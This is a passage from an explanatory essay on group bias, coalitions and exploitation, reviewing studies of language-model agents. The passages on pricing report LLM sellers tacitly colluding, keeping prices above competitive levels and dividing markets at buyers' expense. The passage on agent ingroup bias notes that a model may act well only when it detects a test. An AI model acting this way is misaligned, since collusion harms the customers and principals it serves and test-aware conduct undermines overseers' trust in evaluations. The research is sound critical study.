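Players also responded to how others behaved. When outsiders gave less to the public account, players gave more to their club in the next round, so the club was partly a way to punish free riders. It could not single them out, though, because a Klee player who moved tokens to the Klee club took the same amount from a generous Kandinsky player as from a stingy one. Players responded about three times as strongly to their own group's giving to the club as to outsiders' giving to the public account.

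Players earned more with the more productive club than with a public account alone. They earned less with the less productive club, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, both sides had equally good clubs. If only one side had had a club, the other would have seen the public account shrink and received nothing in return.

### Language models with a group label

Language models learn from text written by people with these habits. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, praised the ingroup and disparaged the outgroup. So did some models that developers had trained further to follow instructions or suit people's preferences.

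Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, came closer than sentence-completion tests to studying how agents choose whom to reward. They adapted Tajfel's task for 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent played a pupil at a boarding school, and the researchers split the pupils at random into two groups. An agent had to choose one of 13 columns, each of which gave points to two other pupils. Column 7 gave both the same number of points, and lower-numbered columns increasingly favoured the first pupil. When the two pupils came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group.

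The researchers used three sets of columns, which differed in what a gain for one pupil cost the other. These are the average columns chosen:

| Cost to the other pupil | One from each group | Both from own group | Both from other group | One from each group, other group labelled human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About twice the gain | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the gain | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 | 6.72 |
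| About half the gain | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 | 6.95 |

With equal costs, choosing column 4 gives the agent's groupmate 15 points and the other pupil 9, instead of 12 each. In the first row, agents favoured their own side even though this lowered the pupils' combined points. The favouritism was strongest in the last row, where the unequal columns near the end also raised the combined total. Concern for the total might explain an extreme choice there, but not why agents favoured the groupmate. The bias grew over repeated trials, during which the agents wrote reflections and stored them in memory.

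When Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared in all three sets. This main result is nearly the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, which is that agents are biased against people. The bias returned only in runs where the researchers had planted false beliefs about who the counterparts were. No humans took part. The experiment therefore shows that agents are biased against other groups of agents, and that they restrain this bias towards humans when they believe they are dealing with them. It does not show agents siding with one another against the people they work for.

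Wang and colleagues think that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which is plausible, but they did not test this against other explanations. The model may have recognised a question about humans as a test of whether it would behave well. It may also have been imitating schoolchildren, or repeating Tajfel's results, which its training text probably described. If the model has learned such a norm, the norm will be least dependable where an agent cannot tell whether it is dealing with a human, as is common online.

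### "Tribes" whose members never met

Mori and Johnson (2026) claim in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that agents competing for a scarce resource form controlling tribes. They tested this with a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it won't be too crowded. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit from a system that could supply only one or two. An agent scored a point if it made a request and total requests stayed within capacity, or if it made no request and the others exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

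The agents could not communicate, and they did not know who the others were or even that they were language models. After 43 runs, Mori and Johnson pooled the records of 154 agents and sorted them into three groups with k-means clustering, a method in which the researcher chooses the number of groups. Agents in the "opportunistic" cluster requested a unit in about 85% of rounds, those in the "aggressive" cluster in 59% and those in the "conservative" cluster in 20%.

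These clusters are not coalitions. Most members of a cluster never played in the same run, and none could have recognised or favoured another member. The clusters also reflect the personalities written into the prompts. Nearly three quarters of the agents told to be optimistic or to follow trends ended up in the opportunistic cluster, and 58% of those told to be cautious were in the conservative one.

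Belonging to the largest cluster did not help its members either. The opportunistic agents made requests constantly but seldom got anything, because they kept overloading the system together. A coalition of greedy agents would have taken turns. The experiment does show that agents can do collective damage just by reasoning alike. With four agents and two units, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, while agents tossing coins would have done so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson warn that other conditions also differed between the runs with large and small models.

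An experimenter looking for real tribes would have to let agents identify one another and record whether they give way more readily to their own kind. Mori and Johnson mention an earlier study by Takata and colleagues that partly met these conditions. In that study, 20 agents could talk to each other in a similar game, and they formed social groups.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

The evidence that models favour other models is stronger for writing. In the peer-reviewed study *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models saw each pair in both orders, because some tend to pick whichever comes first.

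Models might prefer a model's description just because it is better written. Laurito and colleagues therefore asked people to choose too, without telling them who had written what, and counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeded the human preference.

| Share choosing the model-written description | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products, described by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
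| Papers, described by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, described by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, described by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, described by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, described by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap for products is very large. But only 13 people took part, about six for each kind of item, and the models are all from 2024 or earlier.

The experiment did not tell the models who had written each description. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the bias may therefore have little to do with recognising AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept that the models may be reacting to style. They reply that reacting to style is still a mistake, because a description's style is no evidence of the product's quality, and that people still lose out.

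If models recognised and favoured their own kind, each should like its own writing best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this in the same data, where each of five models had judged writing by all five for each kind of item. After adjusting for each writer's overall popularity and each judge's general preference for model-written text, Żatuchin found that judges favoured their own writing by an extra 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero and extends only to 4.6. By comparison, all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest, but the data are public and came from the original team.

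Other studies that Żatuchin reviews do find that judges favour models from their own family, by 3 to 12 points, when grading answers. When choosing between products, though, they favour one style of prose over another, and a person can get the favoured style by paying for a model to write the advertisement. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax", and it falls hardest on people who cannot afford the best models or don't want to use them.

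People who write differently may be worse off if all models like the same style than if each model prefers its own prose. When each prefers its own, a seller turned away by one model might do better with another. A shared taste puts such a seller at a disadvantage everywhere, even though no agents have agreed to exclude anyone.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software can identify a partner much more exactly than a Klee enthusiast can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

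| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two selfish players who choose independently therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

Suppose each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this can make cooperation stable. The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the two codes are identical and defects if they are not. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program never gets 0, because it cooperates only with an identical program, which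 will cooperate back.

To get this safety, the copy-only program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If another programmer writes the same rule but names a variable differently, the two programs defect against each other and both get 1, even though each would cooperate with its own copies. A program that always cooperates does even worse, getting 0 while the copy-only program gets 5. That goes beyond exclusion, since the cooperating program would have been better off never meeting the copy-only one.

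Minorities do worst under such a rule. Suppose 90% of a large population use one version of the code, 10% use another that differs only in wording, and programs meet at random. Members of the majority average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, while members of the minority average 1.2.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proposed a more open rule. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate when they meet, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S itself.

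If the statement "both programs cooperate" were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. The formal system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the statement itself is therefore provable. Given enough time to search, both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their code differs.

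| Opponent | Copy-only program and opponent earn | FairBot and opponent earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy of itself | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Same rule in different code | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Always cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

FairBot is as safe as the copy-only program, provided the proof system proves nothing false, and it excludes far fewer partners. It still excludes programs whose good conduct nobody can prove. These include most current AI agents, because they run on large neural networks whose behaviour nobody can derive from the code. A program can also be designed to exclude partners it could safely cooperate with. In the same paper, Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone, since it can do so without being punished.

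Agents can also choose strangers as partners based on similarity. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each player see only a single number for how different the two players' policies are, and cooperate if it is small enough. They proved that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as letting the players read each other's full code. The protection against defectors depends on what the number measures. If it compares how the two would act in this game, a player who plans to defect will look different and lose the other's cooperation. But if it compares tone or the name of the developer, a defector can imitate those and get the payoff of 5. Loosening the threshold includes more harmless strangers but also makes it easier for defectors to pass.

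### When identity is a fair proxy

An exact copy of a program is about as trustworthy as a stranger can be, because it will do what the original would do in the same position. Liking Paul Klee's paintings, by contrast, is no evidence of how someone will treat a partner. Most real labels fall somewhere between these two in how well they predict behavior, and it isn't obvious that a label is fair to use just because it predicts something.

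Suppose an agent meets strangers from a group in which 30% would return its cooperation and the rest would always defect. With the payoffs above, trusting all of them earns 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average, while refusing them all earns 1. The label is accurate, and refusing is the better choice. If the agent could tell the two kinds apart, it would earn 3 from each cooperator and 1 from each defector, or 1.6 on average. A check is therefore worth making unless it reduces the payoff by more than 0.6. An agent that skips such a check harms itself a little, and it harms the honest 30% much more, since each of them gets 1 instead of 3 because of what others in the group would have done. Using the label looks like ordinary caution unless a worthwhile check exists, in which case it looks like discrimination.

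A group's prediction that outsiders will defect can also be accurate because the group excludes them. Two factions of programs that cooperate only with their own copies each correctly predict that the other will defect, but only because neither will cooperate first. The players in Chakravarty and Fonseca's game could end up in the same position, since each side gave less to the public account after the other had given less. A group in this position cannot justify its distrust by how outsiders treat it.

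Sharing a model is weaker evidence that two agents will act alike than sharing code, because agents built on the same model may have different instructions and act for principals who want opposite things. In Mori and Johnson's runs with three agents and one available unit, the same large models overloaded the system in 25% of rounds when the prompts told them to be cautious and in 89% when the prompts told them to be optimistic. An agent that trusted the others because they ran on the same model would have known very little about what they would do.

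Some groups choose members by identity because their purpose is tied to that identity. A faith school or a society for speakers of a minority language would lose its purpose if it had to ignore people's faith or language, and small communities often have to pool their resources to sustain such institutions. This defence, like the appeal to freedom to choose partners, depends on outsiders having alternatives, as both sides did in the club-goods game.

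It has no force for an agent that is buying a toaster. The agent's principal wants a good toaster and doesn't care whether a person or a machine described it. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, the two descriptions were of the same product, so a preference between them could not have reflected any difference in the goods. A buying agent could also make a better check by comparing plain lists of features, like those the researchers had GPT-4 extract from each seller's text to prepare the experiment, without reading the sales prose.

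## How agreements between agents raise costs for outsiders

If toaster sellers have agreed not to compete, a buying agent can still compare features, but its principal will pay more whichever toaster it picks. The principal is worse off even though nobody has excluded them from a group they wanted to join. To measure what such agreements cost, economists need a model in which one group's decisions change what everyone else gets.

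### Three sellers and their buyers

Suppose three sellers offer the same product, and each decides how much to bring to market. The margin, or price minus the cost of making a unit, equals 12 minus the total quantity. The sellers have no other costs. If they bring 9 units in total, for example, they earn 3 on each.

A seller who takes the others' total quantity as given earns the most by subtracting it from 12 and supplying half of what remains. If all three compete and each supplies 3 units, each seller faces 6 units from the other two, and half of the remaining 6 is 3, so no seller can earn more by changing. Each earns 3 × 3 = 9.

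Buyers also gain, because most of them would have paid more than the price. Economists call this gain the buyers' surplus. It ranges from about 9 for the keenest buyer to zero for the buyer of the last unit, so the average gain is 4.5 a unit, or 40.5 on 9 units.

If two of the sellers form a coalition and choose their quantity together, the market has two decision-makers instead of three, and each supplies 4 units at a margin of 4. If all three combine, they supply 6 units at a margin of 6.

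| Sellers' grouping | Total quantity | Margin | Sellers' earnings | Buyers' surplus | Total for sellers and buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All separate | 9 | 3 | 9 each | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Two together, one outside | 8 | 4 | 16 for the pair, 16 for the outsider | 32 | 64 |
| All three together | 6 | 6 | 36 between them | 18 | 54 |

A seller working alone earns 9 or 16, depending on whether the other two form a coalition. This difference is an externality, an effect that a coalition has on outsiders. A partition function can describe this market because, unlike a characteristic function, it takes the others' grouping into account. *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (De Clippel and Serrano, 2008) traces partition functions to work by Thrall and Lucas in 1963.

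In this case, an outsider can gain from being outside the agreement. The pair reduces its output from 6 units to 4, which raises the margin for all three sellers. The third seller responds by increasing its output from 3 units to 4. The pair earns 16 in total, less than the 18 the two sellers earned when they competed.

Buyers are also outsiders, and every agreement in the table costs them money. The sellers' grand coalition is "efficient" only if buyers are ignored, and is the worst of the three outcomes when they are counted. When all three sellers combine, buyers pay 3 more on each of the 6 units they still buy, which transfers 18 to the sellers. Buyers also lose 4.5 of surplus on the 3 units they no longer buy, and sellers lose the 9 they used to earn on those units. Overall, sellers gain 9 and buyers lose 22.5, a net loss of 13.5.

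The first pair of sellers helped its rival and harmed its customers, but some coalitions do the opposite. Suppose that two sellers cut their costs by 6 a unit by sharing a factory. Together they now supply 8 units, and the third seller supplies 2. The third seller's earnings fall from 9 to 4, but the buyers' surplus rises from 40.5 to 50 because the price has dropped. A rival's complaint is therefore a poor guide to whether buyers have been harmed, and it is not obviously wrong to harm a rival by winning its customers with a cheaper product.

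### Why some agents stay out

If the three sellers share 36 equally, each gets 12. A seller who stays out while the other two form a cartel gets 16, so each might prefer to stay out. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, describe a firm in this position, which has to predict whether the others will form a smaller cartel without it before it decides to stand alone.

If one of the three sellers in this market stays out of the agreement, the other two won't stay together, because they would earn 8 each as a pair but 9 each if they competed. The seller who stayed out would then earn 9 rather than the 16 it hoped for, so it does better to join and earn 12.

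The prediction changes with six sellers. If the sellers in this market form k separate groups, each group earns (12/(k + 1))². All six together would again earn 36, or 6 each. If one stays out, the other five earn 3.2 each as a cartel, compared with about 2.9 each if all six compete separately, so they have a reason to stay together. The outsider earns 16. That seller's refusal to join lowers the sellers' total from 36 to 32 but raises the buyers' surplus from 18 to 32.

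The economist Eric Maskin discussed this kind of temptation in his 2003 presidential address to the Econometric Society, claiming that positive spillovers can stop the grand coalition from forming even when it would produce the most for its members. In an example that de Clippel and Serrano take from the address, any two of three players can produce a public good, which the third can enjoy without helping. All three together produce 24. Players a and b can produce 12, a and c can produce 13, and b and c can produce 14. A player who stays out while the other two cooperate gets 9, and if nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0.

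The grand coalition is efficient because it produces more than the 23 that the best pair and its outsider have between them. But each person can get 9 by leaving the work to the other two, who go ahead anyway because otherwise they would get nothing. Giving all three at least 9 would take 27, more than the grand coalition produces. De Clippel and Serrano analyse a version in which the players announce in turn which coalition they want, and each coalition divides its proceeds by a rule based on the Shapley value. The first player to speak chooses to be alone. If the outsider got 0 instead of 9, the same rule would make the grand coalition the best option for everyone.

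Maskin also made two wider claims about a bargaining procedure he devised, in which players arrive in a fixed order. The first player offers to pay the second to cooperate. If the second refuses, the two bid against each other for the third, and the bidding continues until the last player has chosen a side. Maskin claimed that the grand coalition always forms when spillovers are zero or negative, and that when there are no spillovers, each player's average payoff over all possible orders is the Shapley value. His proofs assumed three players, and de Clippel and Serrano found four-player games in which the claims fail.

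In the first game, there are no spillovers, and players a, b, c and d arrive in that order. All four together can earn 120. If b refuses a's offer, c will join b for nothing and b will get 100, so a would have to pay b 100. If b joined a, c could refuse to join them, hire d for 1 and keep 29 of the 30 that c and d can earn together. Player a would therefore have to pay at least 129 to form a coalition worth 120. Instead, a hires d for 1 and they earn 10, while b and c earn 100, for a total of 110. Player c gets nothing, because c could demand 29 and that makes the larger coalition too expensive for a. If c could promise in advance to accept 5, a would earn 15 instead of 9 by bringing everyone together.

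In the second game, the grand coalition forms in every order and has 10 to share, but player a receives 3 on average, less than its Shapley value of 3.25. Player a can earn 1 with any single partner, which counts toward its Shapley value but is too little to affect the bidding. So even when bargaining produces an efficient result, it may not give players the shares that are fair by this standard.

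De Clippel and Serrano still agree with Maskin that spillovers can by themselves cause an inefficient result, as in the public-good example. They add that a fixed sharing rule can also cause one. In another of their games, three players can earn 18 together, which the Shapley value divides into 7, 6 and 5. The first two can earn 16 without the third, or 8 each, so they leave the third out, much as two of the engineers would if they had to share equally.

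These failures go against a common belief in economics, associated with Ronald Coase, that people who know all the facts and can sign any contract will reach an efficient agreement. Ray and Vohra examine this belief under favourable conditions, assuming that information is complete and that members keep any agreement they make. The belief holds for two players, who will work together if that is better for both. With three or more players, Ray and Vohra find that inefficient results are common when agreements are permanently binding, because a group can commit itself before the others have decided.

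Renegotiation sometimes helps. In the public-good example, a player who has stayed out with 9 could later join the other two, who have at most 14 between them, and all three could share the difference between their current total and 24. Ray and Vohra report that renegotiation can restore efficiency under some conditions, such as when there are no externalities, but not in general. This may be because a player who expects a payment for joining later has more reason to stay out at first.

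Everyone has reason to want the last agreement signed when the agreements are to build a flood barrier, but when they are between sellers, the sellers' customers have reason to hope the last one is never signed.

### Language models that set prices

The sellers in these models know they are forming a cartel, but software can also raise prices when nobody has asked it to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions pay. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than competing sellers would. Later researchers disputed why this happened. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews studies suggesting that similar prices can arise because the programs haven't explored enough alternatives. The programs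 also needed long and costly training, which made them unattractive to real firms.

Language models come ready to use. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two of them compete for 300 rounds in a market of the kind Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent set the price for one seller. It saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It couldn't send messages, and nobody told it that its competitor was a computer program. A version of the paper from August 2026 adds a newer model.

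The sellers' products differed slightly, so competition did not push prices all the way down to the unit cost of 1. Two competing sellers would each charge 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that told the agent to maximise the user's long-run profit and to explore different pricing strategies. The first also told it to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options to gather data, and noted that a seller who charges less than a competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion or suggested avoiding price wars.

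The agents in the original experiment ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, with 21 runs for each prompt. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above even the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profits were close to the most they could have earned.

| | Average price | Average profit per seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
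| GPT-4, second prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, second prompt changed to prefer early profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, first prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, two months after OpenAI released it, using high reasoning effort and only the first prompt. The average price, 1.79, was about 70% of the way from the competitive benchmark to the monopoly one, but the average profit was only 43% of the way. Under the demand formula, two sellers who always charged 1.79 would each earn more than 32, which is above the average profit in the test. Prices must therefore have varied widely between runs or between the two sellers. This much more capable model still charged well above the competitive price on average, but its sellers did not maintain a stable cartel in every run.

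It is hard to predict from a prompt what customers will pay. The second prompt's remark about lower prices gave the agents no new information, because when Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether undercutting would sell more, they said yes in all 20 trials. A third prompt described early profits as better than later ones. This should weaken collusion, since a seller who cuts the price gains now and loses later, but the agents charged about the same as before and mentioned price wars in their plans more often.

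These written plans affect prices. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price was about 0.04 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. This experiment does not show whether the agents also enforce high prices by punishing a seller who cuts them.

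Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a shopkeeper into a cartel, and it answered that it would not. Several shopkeepers could rely on that answer in good faith, let the chatbot set their prices, and all end up overcharging their customers.

The seller who keeps prices high may not be the one who profits most. In runs where one agent had the first prompt and the other had the second, the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Lee found the same pattern between models from different companies in markets with four sellers. When two sellers ran on a Gemini model and two on a DeepSeek model, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The DeepSeek sellers received 87% of the extra profit a full cartel would have brought them, and the Gemini sellers received 59%. Like the third seller in the earlier example, the DeepSeek sellers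 earned more by charging less while others kept prices high.

### Dividing two markets without a word

Sellers can also avoid competition by keeping to separate products. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied two firms that could each make products A and B. In the main version, one firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. For 50 rounds, agents chose how much of each product to make. They could not communicate, and both firms in a run used the same model. The six models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

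The paper's demand formula implies that two competing firms would make both products and earn about 1,444 each per round. If each firm made only the product it could make more cheaply and charged the monopoly price, each would earn 1,800 and the buyers' surplus would fall by a third. In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, the agents divided the products completely, and the buyers' surplus was about 73% of the competitive level.

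Part of this division was reasonable, because the cheaper producer now made every unit and the savings offset most of the loss to buyers. With full division at monopoly prices, buyers would lose about 889 a round and the firms would gain 711. When both firms have a cost of 50 for both products, specialising saves nothing, so buyers would lose about 972 while the firms would gain only 278. Lin and colleagues, who also tested equal costs, report that across their experiments many of the models could divide the products effectively but only a few restricted output at consumers' expense. A firm with a product to itself can still sell plenty of it at a moderate price, so dividing a market isn't always costly to buyers.

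Lin and colleagues interpret the division as tacit collusion because agents that had left a product did not return to it, although they could have made a short-term profit by doing so. By the formula, a firm that went back while its rival was making the monopoly quantity would have gained 200 in that round. Judging by their notes, some agents considered what the rival might do. One agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to watch whether its competitor was "attempting coordination or market division".

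The agents divided the market without talking to each other, but the prompt may have helped. The prompt given to both agents included advice that producing very little of a product, or none, could be justified if this earned more, especially when costs were high. Lin and colleagues varied the model, the costs and the randomness of the answers, but they don't report a version without that advice.

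Buyers who use their own agents may also be harmed. *Institutional AI* (2026), which runs new experiments in Lin and colleagues' market, describes work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers each learn to exploit the biases of LLM shopping agents. The platform's and sellers' strategies complement each other and harm consumers, even though they have made no agreement.

### High prices through poor play

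All these experiments compare the agents' prices with the price that skilled, self-interested competitors would reach. This is a fair test of collusion only if agents that are not colluding would reach that price too. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) tested this in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers and a trade takes place when two offers meet. Stock exchanges work similarly. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith found that groups of people in such auctions soon traded close to the competitive price, even though they knew only their own values or costs.

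Struski and colleagues replaced the people with 11 buying agents and 11 selling agents, each of which could trade one unit per round. The competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00. They ran ten five-round markets with each of three models. By the last round, people had almost reached the competitive outcome, but the models had not.

| Fifth round | Trades | Average price | Share of possible gains from trade |
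| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 91% |
| People in Smith's experiment | 6 | $2.03 | not reported |

GPT-5.4 agents improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited until the gap had almost closed, so the round often ended before they could make trades that would have benefited both sides. This behaviour suggests a simpler explanation than collusion for the prices, which on their own might lead an investigator to suspect the Gemini sellers of running a cartel and the GPT-5.4 buyers of running one against the sellers. Struski and colleagues warn that a price above the competitive level is therefore weak evidence of collusion among language models, and so is a series of one-cent price cuts, which other researchers have interpreted as a sign of collusion.

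This doesn't explain away the results of Fish and colleagues, whose market was different and much simpler. They had also checked that GPT-4 could find a profitable price. As the only seller, it came within 1% of the highest possible profit in 96% of later rounds, too often for mere guessing. But finding the best price is easier without a rival, so we can't tell from this test how GPT-4 would price if it were trying only to compete.

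Lee's experiment includes clear cases of both collusion and poor play. The four sellers used the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination had 20 runs. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the next table, a profit score of 0 is the competitive level and 100 the monopoly level, while a buyer surplus score of 0 is the monopoly level and 100 the competitive level.

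| Four sellers using | Average price | Sellers' profit score | Buyers' surplus score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 1.91 | 79 | 21 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72 | −19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24 | 76 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15 | −11 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 94 |

The Claude sellers' results look like those of a cartel, since they earned much more than they would have by competing, and did so by charging customers more. The GPT sellers charged the highest prices but earned less than they would have by competing. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level in 14 of the 20 runs, and their written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices. Most Gemini runs were profitable, but in four, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they happened to start with. Each made less than half the competitive profit in those runs, yet described the situation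 in its notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Under the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, those four markets were not collusive relative to competition, because the supposed colluders did worse. Their customers were still worse off than they would have been under a well-run cartel. A buyer who pays 3.00 loses the same amount whether the sellers are colluding or confused. But if someone pointed out the price, confused sellers would want to lower it because they would earn more, whereas a successful cartel would earn less by doing so.

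## When a coalition exploits a weaker party

A customer who pays a cartel's price usually still gains from the purchase, since otherwise they would keep their money. Even when all three sellers in the earlier market combine, buyers have a surplus of 18. If the sellers exploit these buyers, they do so through deals that leave the buyers better off than they would be without them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) calls exploitation mutually beneficial when the exploited party also gains. Harmful exploitation, such as slavery, leaves victims worse off than they were before and worse off than they had a right to be. Philosophers have written more about the mutually beneficial kind because it is harder to explain what is wrong with it. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert will die without water, and a trader sells them a bottle for $1,000. The hiker gains by buying,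 so to complain they have to compare this deal with a fairer one. Saying that the trader used the hiker's weakness isn't enough, because chess players use each other's weaknesses and nobody objects.

### What makes an advantage unfair

One possible standard is an equal division of the gains, though it can't explain every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who adds $10 an hour to an employer's income and could barely live on $2. At a wage of $3, the employer takes $7 of the $8 gain and the worker gets $1. In the hiker's case, the price is outrageous even though the hiker seems to gain more, since the hiker's life is saved and the trader gets at most $1,000.

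In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer judged fairness by the price in a competitive market, which is roughly what informed people would agree on if each side could easily deal with someone else. John Locke had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could charge the going rate for corn in a port close to famine, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally cost 100.

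Wertheimer's standard works well for cartels. The three sellers make a margin of 6 on each unit when they combine, but would make 3 if they acted separately and almost nothing in a market with very many sellers, so their customers overpay by either measure. The standard offers less protection to people who have too many rivals. In the glove market, the owners of right gloves get nothing because there is one right glove too many. Since that is the competitive price, they have no grounds for complaint under Wertheimer's standard.

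Some early twentieth-century economists, including Joan Robinson, compared a worker's pay with what the worker adds to production. By that measure, A and B exploit engineer C in the division of 49, 49 and 2, because C adds 10 and receives 2. But A and B are interchangeable with C, so each also adds only 10 to the other two, and paying everyone 10 would use only 30 of the 100. A related objection in the encyclopedia is that each extra worker usually adds less than the one before, so early recruits would deserve more than late ones for the same work. The Shapley value avoids both problems because it averages each member's contribution over every order of joining and divides the whole amount.

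In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is a form of domination in which people use their power over someone vulnerable to enrich themselves. In one of his examples, a person who could easily rescue someone trapped in a pit offers to do so only in return for a huge sum or work in a sweatshop. On this account, exploitation depends on power rather than price, so even a competitive wage can be exploitative if the people who pay it have power over those who must accept it.

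Forming a coalition can create this kind of power. As long as A and B might bid against each other for C's help, C can threaten to side with one of them. Once A and B promise not to bid against each other, C depends on both and may have to accept 2. Someone who buys the cheapest vote in a legislature also takes advantage of a weak position, but a legislator who can turn to another proposer is less dependent. The difficulty with this account is that people can cheat others over whom they have no power, and people with power sometimes offer good terms. The account is most useful for explaining why a vulnerable person has to accept a deal, but judging how bad the deal is still requires a standard for prices.

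Neither account settles whether an exploiter must intend to take advantage. Hillel Steiner, in *A Liberal Theory of Exploitation* (1984), argued that intent is unnecessary. He held that a person exploits another by getting something for less than it would have cost if nobody had violated anyone's rights. Suppose a gang unlawfully keeps away a firm that would have offered C 30, and another firm hires C for 20. C loses 10 and the hiring firm gets a bargain, although it has violated no one's rights and may never have heard of the gang.

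This approach is useful for software because an investigator can look for a bad deal, and for whatever prevented a better one, without first deciding what a language model intends. It also shows how excluding one party can lead to the exploitation of another. However, it requires a prior theory of rights and does not settle how much blame an unwitting exploiter deserves.

### Roemer's coalition test

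The economist John Roemer asked how a group would do if it left and took a fair share of society's property with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation* quotes a version he published in 1982. It gives three conditions under which the rest of society exploits a coalition S:

1. If S left with an equal share per person of all transferable property, and with its own labour and skills, S would be better off than now.
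2. If everyone else left on the same terms, they would be worse off than now.
3. If S left with only what it already owns, everyone else would be worse off than now.

The first condition in the quoted version has "worse off", which must be a misprint, since a group that would lose by leaving on equal terms has no complaint. A second 1982 version, also quoted in the notes, confirms this. There, Roemer calls a coalition exploited if it would get more by leaving than it gets now.

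Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can each use up to 20 units of compute (time on powerful computers), and each unit yields 2 units of output. A and B own all 60 units of compute, 30 each. C uses 20 of them to produce 40 units of output, and A and B give C 20 of those. A and B produce 80 themselves, so they end up with 100 between them.

| | C gets | A and B get together |
|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 20 | 100 |
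| The two sides separate, each agent taking 20 units of compute | 40 | 80 |
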